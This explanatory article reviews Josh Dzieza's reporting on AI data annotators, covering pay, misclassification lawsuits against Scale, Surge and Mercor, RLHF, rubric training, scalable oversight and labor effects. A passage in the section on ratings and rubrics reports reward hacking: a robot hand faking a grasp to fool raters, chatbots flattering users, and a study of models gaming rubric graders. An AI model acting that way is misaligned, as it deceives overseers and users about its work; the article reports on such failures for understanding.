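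The people in the 2026 feature differ a good deal from those in the 2023 one.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Kenyan graduates and students; Americans looking for online work | Writers, designers, lawyers and scientists short of work |
| Location | Kenya and the US, among other countries | Apparently mostly the US |
| Main tasks | Labeling images, ranking chatbot answers | Writing rubrics and ideal answers, finding requests that defeat a model |
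| Pay | $1–3 an hour in Kenya; mostly $10–30 in the US | $16–21 an hour for tagging videos; $45 and up advertised for copywriting |
| Supervision | Tests, ratings and account bans | Managers on Slack, target times and tracking software |

Part of the difference comes from whom Dzieza chose to interview. Chen told him and Field that developers still buy the older kinds of data, so work like that done in Kenya has probably not disappeared. The shift toward American experts had also begun by 2023, when Scale was advertising $45 an hour for legal knowledge and $25 for poetry.

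Expertise raises pay only on tasks that need it. Despite her long career in design, Lindsay earned $16 an hour for tagging videos, well within the range that Remotasks paid Americans in 2023. By contrast, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported in October 2026 that a radiologist had earned about as much in an hour as another contractor had in a week. The $400 in the title is an advertised maximum, and a high hourly rate brings in little if the project stops after two days, as Katya's first one did.

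### The lawsuits

Workers have sued Scale, Surge and Mercor, arguing that the companies control them too closely to call them independent contractors. The case against Scale has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Mercor's workers later described similar treatment to Dzieza.

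California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business in the same trade. The second condition is a problem for Scale because it sells annotated data. Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, and the court has given preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The money is for people who did the work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, which excludes Kenyan annotators like Victor. The federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale in May 2025, Gazetteer SF reported.

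Later that month, a worker sued Surge over the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The suit also includes a claim for unpaid training. In *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, Dzieza said that close control of contractors and unpaid training were both "systemic" in the industry when he wrote about it in 2023. That was true of Remotasks, but the Surge workers he interviewed then told him their training was paid.

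Mercor faced three class actions over misclassification by the time the 2026 feature came out. Glenn Danas, a partner at the law firm Clarkson, which was suing the company, told Dzieza that data workers are in some ways worse off than Uber drivers. Drivers have to be in the city where they work, so they can organize there, whereas a data vendor can recruit somewhere cheaper, as Joe had seen happen in Nairobi.

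Mercor faced more suits that spring. Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that workers filed at least seven class actions against it within weeks of a data breach at an outside company. In May a worker sued in federal court in Texas, alleging that Mercor had misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to Koo (2026) in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*. Morse (2026) reported in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* that Mercor asked the judge in June to send that case to arbitration. If the judge agrees, a private arbitrator will hear the claim instead of a court, and the worker will probably have to pursue it alone.

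## What has he said about AI itself, and how have his judgments held up?

Most of what Dzieza has said about AI itself is in his reporting on annotators, where he had to explain what their work does to a model to show why companies pay for it. These explanations appear alongside the opinions of researchers and executives who often have something to sell.

### From ratings to rubrics

In "AI Is a Lot of Work", Dzieza explains reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that gave ChatGPT its conversational manner. Contractors first write examples of how the chatbot should behave, such as questions with correct answers, or requests for help with a crime followed by polite refusals. Engineers train the chatbot on these examples. Other contractors then send it prompts and rank its answers, as Anna did with Sparrow. With enough rankings, engineers can train a second model to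 predict which answers people will prefer. This model can rate far more answers than people could, and the engineers use its ratings to train the chatbot further.

Dzieza warned that this process can reward answers that only sound right. Raters may prefer accurate answers, but the chatbot doesn't learn to check its claims against logic or an outside source. It may pick up only the confident style and jargon of those answers and use them in false ones. He cited an early project in which OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train a virtual robot hand to grab an object. The hand learned to wiggle between the object and the raters so that it only appeared to have grabbed the object.

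Raters also disagree with each other. OpenAI researchers training a model to summarize text agreed on whether a summary was good only 60% of the time, not much better than chance for a yes-or-no question. When Sparrow's makers tried rating its answers, four of them debated whether it had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice.

This part of the 2023 feature has held up well. By December 2025, Dzieza and Field were calling preference ratings "a crude signal" from which models learned tricks such as telling users they had made an excellent point. Hiring experts as raters often just made the answers sound more expert. Dzieza is partly confirming his own earlier view, but developers had also started paying billions of dollars for a different kind of feedback, which is better evidence.

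The new approach came from programming. A computer can check whether code runs and produces the right output, so a model can try many solutions and learn from the ones that work. Legal briefs and advertisements have no such test. Dzieza explains in "You Could Be Next" that developers therefore paid professionals to write rubrics, hoping models would learn other kinds of work the way they had learned to code. People in the data industry told him and Field that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run.

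Some rubrics grade what a model does in a simplified copy of real software, such as DoorDash. Mercor also has teams of lawyers or consultants invent a company's paperwork. One worker described spending several 16-hour days producing slide decks, meeting notes and financial forecasts, which a second team used to write problems that the model couldn't solve.

Rubrics may not solve the original problem. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the developer Cohere, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning works toward a single measure of success and copes badly with conflicting values. A model can also learn to game a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model against one automated grader and had three other leading models judge the results. They looked for models that exploit the grader and for rubrics that omit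 something important. Either fault could lead a model to repeat the trick with the robot hand. Scale AI, which published the study, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells both training data and tests of models.

### When the raters can't keep up

All of these methods depend on someone being able to recognize a good answer. Dzieza wrote in 2023 that bad output used to look like gibberish, but that mistakes get harder to spot as models improve. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Dzieza's example was the launch of Google's chatbot Bard. In Google's own demonstration, Bard confidently and wrongly stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system.

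He described two possible remedies, both using AI to help people supervise AI. In a trial by Surge and Anthropic, people answered questions about a long text with the help of an unreliable AI assistant, on the theory that they would learn its weaknesses and work around them. The other was to have two AIs debate while a person decides which is right. John Schulman, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that nobody had yet made such methods work well in practice. Edwin Chen of Surge thought people would always have to monitor AI because it is a "kind of alien entity".

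The examples of weak models in the 2023 feature are now out of date. Chen said then that GPT-4 could write complex prose but couldn't pick out the adjectives in a text, and Anna wasn't worried about losing her job to a chatbot that still did such strange things. Dzieza wrote that AI has "no understanding of the world". He was discussing software that labels shirts, and the description is much less convincing for the models in his 2026 feature, which workers struggled to get wrong answers from. His point about oversight has held up better. If a linguist with a master's degree can hardly find a question that a model gets wrong, the model's remaining mistakes will be difficult for anyone to catch.

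### Does AI remove work or reorganize it?

The line "AI doesn't replace work" in the 2023 feature is Erik Duhaime's, not Dzieza's. Duhaime is the chief executive of Centaur Labs, which sells annotated medical data. Engineers once predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, but Duhaime expected a longer chain of work, in which one person checks that the AI is getting the right kind of scan, another checks its conclusion, and a second AI writes a report that goes to another person.

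Dzieza's prediction was more guarded. He wrote that you may not lose your job to AI, but that the job "might become more alien, more isolating, more tedious". He compared AI to the typewriter, which ended the drudgery of handwriting but produced so much paperwork that companies needed new offices full of clerks and typists. This argument was less familiar in June 2023. Ari Shapiro, who interviewed him for NPR's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans* (2023), introduced the annotators as people whose jobs AI had created, after a lot of talk about the jobs it would eliminate.

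Many of the people Dzieza interviewed for the 2026 feature had lost their jobs. Ernest was an online tutor until his company replaced him with a chatbot. By the time Dzieza spoke to him, his work was listening to recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marking, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking. Dzieza had correctly predicted what Ernest's work would be like, though he was wrong that Ernest would keep his old job.

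Dzieza now allows for both outcomes. He wrote in 2026 that AI may make large categories of workers obsolete, or it may instead automate particular tasks and move people to other parts of the production process, where some will fix mediocre AI output and others will write rubrics to improve it. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu told him that something similar happened to weavers, who were self-employed artisans until machines forced them into factories, where they worked longer hours for less pay.

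Dzieza's interviews can't show which outcome is more common. He looked for people who train AI, so almost everyone he found had some work, and people who lost a job and found nothing wouldn't appear in the story. He also cites Handshake's figures from August 2025, when job postings on the site were down more than 16% in a year and each posting was getting 26% more applications. But a weak job market can have many causes. Executives' statements are no better as evidence. Dellinger (2026), in *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*, described a change in their language, from replacing workers to giving them a new coworker, but that change doesn't show how many people they employ.

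### Will developers keep paying for human data?

Dzieza wrote in 2023 that annotation "is never really finished", though engineers often see it as a temporary chore, because models fail in situations that their training data doesn't cover. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman because its software could avoid cyclists and pedestrians but not someone walking a bicycle across the street. The more places people use AI, the more such cases turn up, and someone has to label them. He added that whenever AI had made one form of annotation obsolete, demand for more sophisticated forms had risen.

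That year Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, publicly predicted that AI developers would soon spend as many billions of dollars on human data as on computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that they would need less data as AI improved. Each man's prediction suited his own company, because Scale AI sold data and OpenAI bought it.

The $10 billion estimate for 2025 and Handshake's growth since then suggest that spending has so far gone the way Wang and Dzieza expected. Wang's actual prediction was bolder, though, and spending on data has very probably not caught up with spending on computing. Dzieza and Field don't give a total for computing, but they describe data center construction as "gargantuan".

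Some evidence supports Altman. Amazon decided to stop accepting new users on Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks, from July 30, 2026, according to *Amazon's 'Artificial Artificial Intelligence' Is Being Eaten by AI* (Wright, 2026). Fei-Fei Li used the site to find thousands of people to label the photos for ImageNet, the dataset behind a decade of progress in machine learning. If AI can now do the simple tasks that made Mechanical Turk useful, Altman was right about that kind of data. But Amazon's decision also fits the pattern Dzieza described, in which cheap labeling disappears while expert work grows. Lewis was working on Mechanical Turk when he was invited to Taskup.ai, which paid far better than anything he had tried before.

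The dispute is mainly about how well models generalize, meaning how much they can do without training on each task. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Dzieza and Field that if AI developers are right about where the technology is going, the need for human data should fall as performance rises. He saw the opposite happening and predicted that high-quality data would become the main bottleneck. Mercor's Brendan Foody agreed that training in one area has limited benefits in others, but Kang's opinion is stronger evidence because he doesn't sell data, whereas Mercor would lose its business if models generalized better.

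Dzieza's forecast is hard to prove wrong as long as developers replace each kind of data they stop buying with another. A lasting fall in total spending would count against it, but the 2025 and 2026 figures show growth. He has become more pessimistic about the workers. The introduction to the 2023 feature described a "vast tasker underclass" that was "not going anywhere". In 2026 he wrote that the number of data workers may keep rising, but that each job will last only until a machine can imitate it, and that people will eventually run out of skills to sell.

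### Companions, archives and PDFs

Dzieza has also written about people who use AI. "Friend or Faux?", his December 2024 feature for The Verge, is about chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The feature, also headlined *What do you love when you fall for AI?*, introduces Naro, a man in rural England who wanted to discuss philosophy with a companion he had created on the app Replika. The chatbot kept asking about his favorite movies and what he did for fun. He found this a bit boring, but his own reaction to the questions surprised him. Its introduction, which Reece (2024) quoted on his blog, describes such relationships as "surprisingly meaningful, unexpectedly heartbreaking, and profoundly confusing".

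Using a chatbot for company has since become common among young adults. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) cites a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of it. Far fewer felt an emotional bond with an AI system. The share was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at under 10%.

*How AI can make history* (2024) follows Mark Humphries, a Canadian historian who wanted to trace 18th-century fur traders through letters, journals and parish records. When Dzieza asked GPT-4 to write a trader's journal entry, it produced a melancholy passage about mist and the fragility of life. In a real entry from 1806, a trader recorded a young man's burial and then immediately mentioned the gum his men had gathered for their canoes. A model that relies on expressions of grief can easily miss a record like that. Humphries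 trained a model on hundreds of real entries and combined it with others in a system he named HistoryPearl.

HistoryPearl still missed things, but Humphries thought it did better than the average graduate student he would hire. He roughly estimated that GPT-4 could do a student's $16,000 summer job in about an hour for $70. This is one man's estimate about his own system, but it is some evidence against the idea that AI mostly reorganizes work. Humphries was more hopeful, because his biggest improvements had come from choosing the right data, which took a historian. Finn and Khosrowi report in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* that major archives increasingly offer AI assistants that answer questions about their collections.

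In February 2026, Dzieza explained in *How many AIs does it take to read a PDF?* why advanced models struggled to read such a common format. A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page, and its text may not be stored in reading order, so software may read straight across two columns and jumble the text. Large models sometimes summarized a file when asked to extract its text, or made up the contents. The company Reducto had more success with a series of small models, one to divide up the page and others to read elements such as tables and charts.

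Hynek Kydlíček, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Dzieza that the problem was solved in about 98% of cases but that nobody could guarantee a correct result. The remaining errors may be hard to notice. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compares nine conversion tools and highlights "silent normalization", in which a tool changes unusual text to a more standard form. A reader who sees only the converted text has no reason to suspect a mistake.

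### Extinction risk, alignment and regulation

In his three features on training data and his articles on historians and PDFs, Dzieza takes no position on whether AI could cause human extinction. The article on historians mentions "the world-conquering superintelligence some predict", but only to contrast it with better database management. RLHF and scalable oversight are central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Dzieza explains how both work and why they are difficult, but does not say whether he thinks developers will succeed.

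He is more direct about labor law, writing in the 2026 feature that current regulations leave independent contractors "almost wholly unprotected", though he doesn't propose a new law. The article's main proposal comes from Acemoglu, who suggests that people who produce data may need organizations like unions, with some form of collective ownership, so that companies can't play them off against each other to lower the price.
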